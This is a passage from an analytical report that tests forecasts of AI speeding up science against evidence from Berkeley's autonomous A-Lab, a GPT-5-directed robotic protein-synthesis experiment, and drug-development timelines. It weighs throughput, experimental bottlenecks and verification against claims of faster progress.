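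Such growth matters little while AI contributes only a small share of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start their calculation when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. They think this is likely within 20 years. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

They then estimate that making a century of progress in ten years would require total effort to grow about 600-fold over that time. The estimate allows for discoveries getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work.

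A simple calculation shows how much the forecast depends on duplicated work. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to effort raised to the power *λ*. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and lower values mean more duplication. Suppose also that human effort would have grown 4% a year for a century. The last column shows how much effort must grow, at a steady rate from today's level, to match that century's progress in ten years.

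| *λ* | Gain in pace from twice the researchers | Growth in effort needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 850-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 25,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 30-million-fold |

For most of these values, the conservative scenario supplies far more effort than a century of progress in a decade requires. It falls short only if *λ* is very low. A low value is possible because copies of one AI model may duplicate more work than human researchers do, as Trammell argues.

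The bigger problem is that the calculation counts only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, and allow for this by raising the required growth from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That allowance is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, which is false if the two are poor substitutes. If they start out equally important and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even unlimited thinking would only double the pace of research.

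They give two main reasons to expect better than that. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and studying the results, and society would have a strong incentive to pay for more experiments. They also measure progress as an average across all fields, so they say there could be a century of progress overall even with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced fast enough.

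MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics, because drug experiments are slow and expensive. Their forecast averages progress across fields, so it could come true even if Amodei's forecast for biology fails. That average also requires some way of weighing a theorem against a medicine, and for a patient, new theorems may not make up for a lack of new medicines.

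### How the forecast has fared since 2024

AI researchers were already divided on such forecasts before Amodei wrote. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. The median answer gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. The median estimates for explosive progress were 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within 30 years.

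Amodei's later statements mostly concern when powerful AI will arrive. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, but says it could take considerably longer. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, reports that in February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident that the "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about whether skills AI learns on easily checked tasks would carry over to tasks that are hard to check.

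AI has since met part of his definition by proving famous theorems. But the failures that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found in open-ended research suggest that it had not met the rest by mid-2026. The forecast's five to ten years begin only once AI meets the full definition, so slow progress in biology today is not evidence against the forecast.

cpwalker thinks Amodei pays too little attention to how scientists share knowledge and choose problems. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, according to research that cpwalker cites, yet the range of topics that scientists study has shrunk by nearly 5%. AI makes it cheaper to work where data are already plentiful, while new tools may come from neglected areas. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the whole increase in papers, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. A 5% narrowing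 also seems a modest price for much higher output, unless the missing topics were the ones that would have produced the next CRISPR.

cpwalker also describes Kosmos, an automated research system from 2025. Its statements were 85% accurate when it analysed data but only 58% accurate when it interpreted what several results meant together. Amodei's virtual biologist would need to be good at interpretation, because that is how a scientist decides which experiment to do next.

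Other critics find the forecast too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks why AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, when it could keep improving and help to build far more computers. A second commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable, because AI could spend many times more thought on them than humanity has ever spent on any subject. This is a fair challenge to the upper limit of his forecast, but the commenter doesn't identify a way around any particular bottleneck.

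Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter argues that human-like robots could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold compared with human hands. Robots could work through the night and waste less time between steps. How much that would help depends on how much of an experiment's time is spent on labour rather than on waiting for cells to grow or chemicals to react.

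## The Berkeley A-Lab: robots making materials day and night

Materials science provides fairly direct evidence of what robots gain by working through the night. At the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. When it opened in February 2023, it had three robot arms and eight furnaces in a 600-square-foot room, according to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023). By then, computers had predicted hundreds of thousands of promising new materials, far more than chemists could try to make by hand.

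### How the A-Lab makes a compound

For the lab's first large trial, researchers chose targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes many crystals known only from calculations. They looked for compounds that contain no radioactive, toxic or very rare elements and should be stable in air. That left 146 candidates, and they picked the 58 whose ingredients they could easily get.

A chemist who wants to make an unfamiliar compound usually starts from a recipe for a similar one. The A-Lab's software does much the same, drawing on 33,343 published recipes to propose up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots weigh out the powders, mix them with ethanol, dry the mixture and heat it in a furnace. They then grind up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Software compares this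 pattern with calculated ones and estimates how much of each compound the powder contains.

If less than half of the product is the target, another program chooses a new recipe. It assumes that powders usually react two at a time, and it keeps a record of which pairs react and what they form. For one target, a calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes kept producing two compounds that had almost no tendency to react further. The program then found ingredients that did not form either one, and the final product was 75% target. The record also shows which recipes would repeat an earlier failure, which can rule out up to 80% of the possible experiments for a target.

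The table shows how long the main steps take for a sample that needs 1,000 °C.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mixing the powders | 9 minutes |
| Heating slowly to 300 °C | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Heating to 1,000 °C | 47 minutes |
| Holding at 1,000 °C | 4 hours |
| Cooling to 100 °C | As long as the furnace needs |
| X-ray scan | 8 minutes |

Even without cooling, that is nearly seven and a half hours, and faster thinking would not shorten any of it. Better judgement might shorten it in some cases. For example, the first stage of heating is slow so that phosphate ingredients don't evaporate, and recipes without phosphates may not need it. But good judgement could also make an experiment longer. Slow reactions caused 11 of the lab's 17 failures, and the usual remedies are to heat the powder for longer, heat it to a higher temperature, or grind it up and heat it again.

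### The 2023 paper and its correction

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 target materials in 17 days. The lab ran about 21 experiments a day, attempting an average of 3.4 targets a day and making 2.4. As far as the researchers knew, 52 of the 58 targets had never been reported made.

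Other chemists objected almost at once. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They found at least one serious problem with 35 of the 36 products they counted as full successes.

The most common problem, which affected 24 of the 36, concerned the order of the atoms. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random. The Materials Project lists only crystals in which each metal has its own fixed positions, so an ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can appear there as a new material. To show that they have made the ordered version, chemists need evidence such as extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but these peaks can be too faint to see if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues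 thought that five of the products, all related to the ancient Egyptian pigment Naples yellow, were probably disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

They also found that the X-ray analysis was often too poor to support any conclusion. For 18 of the 36 products, the calculated pattern matched the measured one very badly and often lacked some of the largest peaks. The software looked for evidence that the target was present without properly checking whether known compounds could explain the pattern just as well. Robert Palgrave of University College London, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the analysis was at "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not one of the critics, thought that the approach deserved publication in a leading journal but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out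 what the lab had made.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the products. He had no doubt that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Nature later corrected the paper, as the chemistry press reported in January 2026. The table compares the original with the corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

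| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Meaning of "new" | No known earlier report for 52 targets | New to the lab's software, not necessarily to science |

The authors removed one compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. Their *Author Correction* says that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes, and that independent reviewers assessed this work. They gave up the claim of novelty but stood by most of the identifications. Leeman and colleagues could still be right that none of the materials was new, because the corrected paper counts a product as a success whether its metals are ordered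 or disordered, so a known disordered compound qualifies.

The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for 44 of the 57 targets. The lab failed to make eight of those 44 and nine of the other 13. Some of the 13 may be impossible to make, which would explain why nobody had reported them. Either way, the 63% success rate probably overstates how well the lab would do with compounds that are really new.

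### What "100 times" counts

According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), the lab now iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This can hardly mean that each round takes a hundredth of the time. If a person completes one round a day, the lab would have to complete one every 14 minutes, but heating in the furnace alone takes more than seven hours.

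The figure almost certainly counts samples. In 2023 Berkeley Lab said that the A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person, and put its capacity at 100 to 200 a day. Those numbers imply that a person processes about two a day, so the 21 experiments a day in the 2023 trial were about ten times a person's output. Over a year and a half, the lab put 2,455 samples through the same procedure, or 4.5 a day, a little more than twice a person's output. It may have processed other samples in other ways during that time, but a capacity of 100 times a person's output is clearly not a long-run average.

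Ceder said in 2023 that the important thing was to iterate rapidly, as scientists do, rather than to work in parallel, but so far the large speedups have come mostly from parallel work.

### Night work, extra furnaces and better recipes

Ceder's group has since built a second laboratory inside a sealed box of nitrogen, for materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) gives average times for each step there. Each sample takes 19 minutes to weigh out, 20 minutes to mix, and 37 minutes to grind and prepare for the X-ray machine. Heating takes 21 hours, or 94% of the total. If the robots' work took no time at all, a single sample would be ready only about 6% sooner.

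Working nights and weekends helps more. A furnace that is never idle can complete eight 21-hour runs a week. A person who loads it once every working day completes five, because the furnace keeps running after the person goes home. The gain is therefore a factor of 1.6, much less than the 4.2-fold difference in hours between a full week and a 40-hour one.

Parallel heating accounts for much more. The laboratory has two furnaces that hold six samples each, so it can heat 12 at once if all the samples in a furnace need the same temperatures. The robots contribute mainly by keeping many furnaces full. Any laboratory can buy more furnaces, but someone has to fill them, and at 76 minutes per sample, 12 samples need about 15 hours of handling, nearly two working days for one person.

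The balance is different for shorter reactions. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that runs chemical reactions, analyses the products and cleans the reactor between runs. They estimate that it could produce 12 times a human chemist's weekly output if it ran several reactors around the clock. Longer hours could account for a factor of up to 4.2, and the extra reactors for the remaining factor of about three.

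Better choices have so far brought smaller or less certain gains. In the 2023 trial, recipes based on published ones produced 30 of the 36 confirmed successes. The program that learned from failures added the other six, an increase of 20%. In the nitrogen laboratory, AI agents based on GPT-5 chose which compounds to try, looking for solids that conduct lithium ions well enough to be useful in batteries. Fei and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 1.33% (one success) in the first 75 samples the agents proposed to 5.33% (four successes) in the last 75. If the agents had learned nothing, chance would still produce an increase at least that large about 18% of the time.

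The A-Lab's search for sodium conductors gives stronger evidence that software can learn from a failed attempt. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that changes the proportions of the elements after each attempt. If an unwanted by-product contains a lot of germanium, for example, the next attempt uses less of it. In one test, 53% of the first product was the desired type of crystal, and the second product was pure. The program went on to find 18 promising compositions in 78 trials. Good choices like these save whole rounds of heating, and extra furnaces are a very inefficient substitute for successive rounds.

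### Faults that need a person

The robots can't yet be left alone all night. According to Sisson, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder bottle can stop the work. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem. If a fault occurs at two in the morning and nobody responds until nine, the delay is about as long as a whole heating run.

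Szymanski and colleagues put the average fault rate at 3.9%. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the faults. At 21 samples a day, the lab would have between one and four faults a day, depending on whether the rate applies to a whole sample or to each of its five tasks. A fault stops the affected task until a person steps in, but other parts of the lab keep running. Faults became rarer as the team learned what tends to go wrong.

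People also refill the powders and clean the sample holders. In the nitrogen laboratory, they seal each sample with film and move it to an X-ray machine outside the box. Fei and colleagues say robots could do all of this, but that leaving some steps to people was better for cost, reliability and flexibility. A faster AI would not remove these jobs, though it might help engineers design better robots.

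### Fast experiments need good checks

A laboratory that makes 100 times as many samples without checking them any better will also make about 100 times as many false claims. The A-Lab ran its experiments in 17 days, but it took more than two years for the chemists involved to establish what it had made and for Nature to correct the paper. A laboratory that ran such a trial every month would have started more than 20 others before the first was corrected.

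Wrong identifications can also spoil later experiments. The A-Lab stops work on a target once its software reports that more than half of the product is the right compound, so a mistake can end a search too early. The software also uses the reactions it infers from each experiment to rule out other recipes, so a mistake can exclude some that might have worked. Szymanski and colleagues think the software is generally reliable at identifying the main compound in a sample, which is what it mostly uses to choose the next recipe, but less reliable with mixtures.

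The lab's checks have improved in some ways. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a study of the temperatures at which pairs of powders start to react, the software first compared the products with two databases of known crystals, which makes it harder to mistake a known compound for a new one. But Rendy and colleagues report that the automated X-ray analysis still missed some minor impurities.

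A laboratory can also inherit errors from the programs that suggest its targets. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, warns that such programs still often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. His example is MatterGen, a Microsoft program that predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When chemists made it, the metals were disordered.

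The battery projects avoid part of this problem because they also measure how well each material conducts ions. A battery maker needs a solid that conducts well and cares much less whether anyone has made it before.

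## GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory: cheaper protein production

A glowing protein also gives a laboratory a simple measure of success, because a brighter sample contains more of the protein. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories, used such a protein to test whether GPT-5 could direct biology experiments. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 and the robots had cut the cost of making the protein from $698 to $422 a gram and raised the yield by 27%.

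The researchers chose the task partly because they could easily check the results by measuring brightness. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao of OpenAI says that designing the best experiment in biology is hard to do and also very hard to verify.

### Making protein without living cells

Drug companies usually make protein medicines such as insulin by putting the protein's gene into living cells and growing the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers break open bacteria, keep the extract containing the machinery for reading genes and building proteins, and add DNA that encodes the protein they want. The mixture also needs amino acids, salts, a source of energy and a buffer to keep its acidity steady. Researchers don't have to wait for modified cells to grow, so they can make and test new proteins quickly.

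Good recipes are hard to find because the ingredients affect one another. With 20 ingredients and three possible concentrations of each, there are about 3.5 billion recipes. Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University set the previous record with a recipe it published in August 2025.

### Six rounds of experiments

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed the contents of plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe, and the remaining wells held comparison samples. A program then checked that the robots could carry out each design, for instance that it used only available ingredients in amounts the machines could dispense. Because some designs failed this check, GPT-5 wrote twice as many as the laboratory needed.

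Robots mixed 20 microlitres in each well, kept the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. Software sent the yields back to GPT-5, which wrote its conclusions in a laboratory notebook and designed the next round. People prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and made many changes between rounds.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no data or example recipes |
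| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Different DNA, better extract, internet access, a computer, fuller data and the Stanford paper |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of the fourth round, including tests in larger wells |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The recipes in the table add up to 28,008, about 1,500 fewer than the 29,527 that Smith and colleagues give for the six rounds. They also give a larger total of 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, which probably includes plates outside the 480 in the six rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger total.

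Early in the first round, yields from wells with the same recipe had a typical scatter of more than 40%. GPT-5 criticised this in its notebook. Ginkgo's staff then diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The typical scatter fell to 17%. Achieving the same precision by averaging would have taken at least 5.5 times as many wells, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. A few days of work on stock solutions can therefore improve precision as much as adding several robotic laboratories.

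GPT-5 made few serious mistakes in its designs. After running the 480 plates, Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two. In one, GPT-5 had changed the amount of a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells held too much liquid. In the other, it had converted units incorrectly, so each well contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

### Where the savings came from

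The price of a gram depends on two things:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

A litre of the Stanford mixture cost $1,676 and made about 2.4 grams of protein, which gives $698 a gram. A litre of the new mixture made 3.04 grams at $422 a gram, so it cost about $1,283. The new mixture was therefore 23% cheaper per litre and made 27% more protein, and the two improvements contributed about equally to the fall in cost per gram.

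Most of the saving on the mixture came from using less extract and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe. That recipe was 30% extract, while Ginkgo's was 25% extract and contained about 40% less DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amounts of extract and DNA, and GPT-5 chose only the other ingredients. Based on a calculation from the published prices, the cheaper chemicals account for about $65 of the $393 saved on each litre, and the extract and DNA account for the other $328.

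GPT-5 may still deserve much of the credit for the higher yield. Using less extract saves money only if the mixture still makes enough protein, and GPT-5 had to find chemicals that allowed this. But the quality of the extract also matters, and Ginkgo improved how it prepared the extract before the fourth round. Smith and colleagues priced the extract at Stanford's rate, so their figure would not include any extra cost of the better preparation.

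Ginkgo could have separated these causes by making the Stanford recipe with its own extract and DNA, in the same type of tube and on the same day as GPT-5's recipes. The published comparison instead uses the yields the Stanford team reported from its own laboratory, so some of the improvement could come from differences between the laboratories.

### Cleverness or throughput

The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 was first able to read the Stanford paper, search the internet and analyse data on a computer, and also had better materials. Any of these changes could have produced much of the improvement. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Jewett considers the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and finds it hard to know how much his laboratory's published work helped.

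The best evidence of GPT-5's ability is a suggestion it made before it saw that paper. The extract needs nucleotides, the units from which cells build RNA, and most recipes supplied them in an expensive, ready-to-use form. GPT-5 suggested adding a cheaper form that the extract can convert, the same substitution that had been central to Stanford's savings. GPT-5 may have pieced the idea together from older research, but a good biochemist would have done so too.

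Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, gives most of the credit to throughput. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he says the breakthrough was that the model could run experiments, and "wasn't that it was so smart". Kelly has a commercial interest in this view because Ginkgo sells robotic laboratories, but Jewett makes the same point as an objection. Jewett points out that the robots ran about 30,000 tests while his students did 1,231 by hand, according to 张 in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制*.

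Testing 24 times as many recipes would help even if the designer learned nothing. If both teams had picked recipes at random and the yields followed a bell curve, the best of 1,231 recipes would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 29,527 about 4.1. The returns to random testing are sublinear, since 24 times as many tests would increase the best recipe's lead over the average by only roughly a quarter. That would still be a respectable gain, but neither team worked at random, so this doesn't explain the actual result.

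Smith and colleagues don't report testing plates designed by a weaker model or by a standard optimiser, a program that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next tests. This would have been a natural comparison, since other researchers had already applied machine learning to cell-free recipes. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's ability and how much from the number of tests.

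The researchers did vary how they chose among GPT-5's designs. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded them. In the next two, the researchers picked at random from the designs that had passed the software check. Costs continued to fall, and some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades. The grading evidently wasn't essential, but we can't tell from this whether another designer would have done as well as GPT-5.

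A better experiment would give GPT-5, an older model and a standard optimiser the same ingredients and the same number of plates, and keep the extract unchanged. In a fourth group, GPT-5 could get only a tenth of the plates. If it did nearly as well with a tenth as with the full number, ability would matter more than throughput. If the optimiser matched GPT-5 with equal plates, GPT-5 would have added little beyond setting up the problem.

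The same difficulty affects what GPT-5 learned about chemistry. In the last round, recipes with spermidine, a cheap compound that may stabilise DNA and RNA, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes would contain spermidine and may have added it to those that were already promising. The cheapest recipe contains no spermidine. Adding spermidine to a random half of otherwise identical recipes would have shown much more clearly whether it increases yield.

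### Five days of incubation in six months

The project took six months, although each batch of protein needed less than a day. The time budget below is calculated from published figures. It assumes that all the plates in a round incubated together for 20 hours and that, as Scientific American reports, GPT-5 spent an hour analysing each round and designing the next.

| | Time | Share of six months |
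|---|---|---|
| Six incubations | 5 days | 3% |
| Analysis and design by GPT-5 | 6 hours | 0.1% |
| Everything else | About 177 days | 97% |

Assuming that plates incubate together is generous, but relaxing the assumption changes little. If only 40 plates could incubate at a time, the six rounds would take 15 batches, or 12.5 days, which is still only 7% of the time. The plates could not have incubated one at a time, because 480 plates would then have taken 400 days. The budget also leaves out the time needed to grow the bacteria used to make extract, but staff could grow them in advance.

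The project spent far longer between rounds than on the reactions themselves, so biology's own pace was not the main delay. The reactions may still have taken up most of the time needed for a single plate, as the physical process did for each sample in the A-Lab's furnaces. GPT-5's thinking was not the main delay either. An infinitely fast GPT-5 would have saved six hours in six months, and one that took ten times as long would have added a little over two days.

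Smith and colleagues describe much of the work that filled the gaps, but not how many days each job took. Staff grew bacteria and made several batches of extract, ordered DNA from an outside company, bought new ingredients and tested stock solutions by hand. The robots also needed time to fill and measure the plates, and they served other projects too. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for 30 hours instead of 20. Over the six months, the robots completed fewer than three of the project's plates a day.

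The first three rounds took about four months, but the last three took only two, with almost the same number of plates. Those later rounds still took about 20 days each, more than 20 times as long as an incubation. If a laboratory removed every delay except incubation and GPT-5's hour of work, it could fit about 200 rounds into six months. No real laboratory could do that, but even a round every four days would be five times as fast as the last three rounds.

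A more capable AI might help by planning better. GPT-5 requested so many new ingredients in its notebooks that the researchers asked it to rank the requests, and it couldn't use the ingredients until the researchers had bought them. A model that had foreseen its needs before the first round could have avoided some of that wait. It could also have ordered the DNA early or told staff when to start the next batch of extract. Ordinary management of this kind would have saved far more time than faster thinking.

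Kelly thinks AI could also remove the delay in sharing results. Laboratories working on the same disease typically learn of each other's results through papers every year or two, and most failed experiments are never published. He imagines a hundred AI scientists who share one robotic laboratory, pursue different hypotheses and exchange all their raw data every day. This could reduce the duplicated work that Trammell worries about, if the scientists actually pursue different ideas.

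Robots could make the extra experiments cheaper as well. Kelly estimates that drug companies and public funders now spend less than 5% of their research budgets on the chemicals and other materials that experiments use up, because staff, buildings and underused equipment cost so much. He expects the figure to be about 90% in a robotic laboratory, which would buy roughly ten times as much data for the same money. Kelly has a commercial interest in these estimates, and they depend on keeping the robots busy.

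### One protein and three kinds of vessel

The robots tested recipes in small wells, but the record low price comes from tests in 2-millilitre tubes that people prepared by hand. Small wells let in less oxygen and usually yield much less protein. The table gives yields in grams per litre.

| Recipe | Cost per gram, in tubes | Yield in tubes | Yield in 96-well plates | Yield in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
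| Stanford record | $698 | 2.39 | Not reported | About 0.25 |
| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Best across vessels | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |

The cheapest recipe made only slightly more protein than the Stanford recipe in the 384-well plates, but 27% more in tubes. Yields in the small wells imperfectly predicted yields in larger vessels, so someone had to retest the promising recipes in those vessels. The recipe that did best across vessels appears to have nearly tripled the Stanford yield in small wells, but that figure is uncertain because the recipe's eight measurements averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.38, and the Stanford yield is an estimate from a chart.

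The recipes may also suit other proteins less well. When the researchers used one of them to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, said that "you get what you screen for", and she expects GPT-5 would find a different recipe if asked to optimise for several proteins at once (Buntz, 2026, *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*). That would take more rounds of experiments, and a medicine that is cheaper to make would still need to be tested in animals and people.

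### A contest with the same robots

Jewett asked whether people or AI would find the better recipe if both had robots. His objection led to a follow-up that could answer part of it. Kelly spent months planning a public match between a leading scientist and OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*. Under the original rules, Jewett could use any AI tool on the market, while OpenAI's agents could use the company's best unreleased models.

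Ginkgo called off that match shortly before the first round, due on 14 September 2026. OpenAI had just announced its Navier–Stokes result, and Ginkgo didn't want to add to scientists' anxiety about AI. 张 reports that Ginkgo replaced the match with an open contest from mid-October to the end of the year, in which any scientist can join a team against OpenAI's agents. Ginkgo's robots make every team's recipes for three proteins, beginning with the one from the February experiment. In later rounds, teams are also judged on qualities such as correct protein folding, which matters for medicines. Teams can add up to ten ingredients of their own to Ginkgo's list, and the human teams and OpenAI's agents can't see each other's choices.

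If all teams get the same number of tests, the contest will compare human and AI designers much more fairly than the February experiment did. It won't show how much GPT-5 contributed to the earlier result, because OpenAI now has better models. If the human teams also use AI, a narrow win for either side will be weak evidence of what people or AI could do alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models designed new proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Designing a protein that binds to a target is closer to invention than adjusting a recipe is. But even if every design had worked, the February question of how much a clever designer adds when a simpler one has the same robots would remain open.

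## Drug development: predictions that must be tested in people

A protein that binds to its target in a laboratory is still far from being a medicine. Even with AI, nobody can yet reliably predict how a new drug will affect patients. Companies have to find out through clinical trials, which take about ten years and eliminate most candidates.

### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that blocks or activates the target, improve it until the body absorbs it well and doesn't break it down too quickly, and choose the best version as their candidate. After safety tests in animals, the candidate enters phase I trials, which mainly test whether people can tolerate it. Phase II trials give the first real evidence of whether it helps patients. Phase III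 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

| Stage | Typical time | Candidates that pass | Candidates that must start for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | | |
| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | | |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | 15 |
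| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | 7 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | 2 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 92% | 1.1 |

The success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, calculated the average times for trials and review from data for 2011 to 2020. The range for finding a candidate comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug company that benefits if the usual process looks slow. The one year allowed for animal tests is a rough estimate.

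Multiplying the success rates gives a drug entering phase I a 6.7% chance of approval. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a figure of 7.9% for three years earlier. Companies also drop drugs that face too much competition, so not every failure is scientific. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that calculations based on movement from one phase to the next can be biased, so 6.7% is approximate.

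If finding a candidate takes 3.25 years, the middle of the range, the whole process takes nearly 15 years. Even if an AI with perfect robots could do all the laboratory and animal work instantly, the trials and review would still take 10.5 years, so the drug would reach patients only 1.4 times as fast. Insilico says it finds candidates in 12 to 18 months, which would save about two years and make the whole process a little less than 1.2 times as fast.

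Clinical development took longer in 2025 than in 2024, rising from 8.9 years to 10, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). That increase of 1.1 years is more than half of the two years Insilico's method saves. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes the delays to slow recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials.

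### What AI has sped up

AI has sped up the design of compounds. Chemists can design a compound much more easily if they know the shape of its target. Measuring that shape used to take months or years, but AlphaFold can predict it in minutes. In one project, Insilico's chemists used a predicted shape to find a compound that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, in 30 days and after making only seven compounds. The compound would still need more work to become a drug candidate.

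AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) cites as one reason researchers value it. But even a perfect prediction of a protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help a patient. Phase II trials have to test that, and only 28% of candidates get through them.

Other AI systems help researchers choose what to test. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system, generates hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two drugs from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and stimulated liver cells to regenerate.

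This is encouraging, but five drugs are weak evidence. If Co-Scientist had no advantage and two of the five drugs worked, there would be a 30% chance that both were among its three picks. If the true success rates were two-thirds for Co-Scientist's picks and one-third for an expert's, researchers would need to test about 35 drugs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison also involved only one expert, and a drug that works in liver cells may still fail in patients.

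The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first within two days. Penadés thinks the suggestion would have saved his team years, but they would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it.

Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because the researchers recruited participants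 through online panels.

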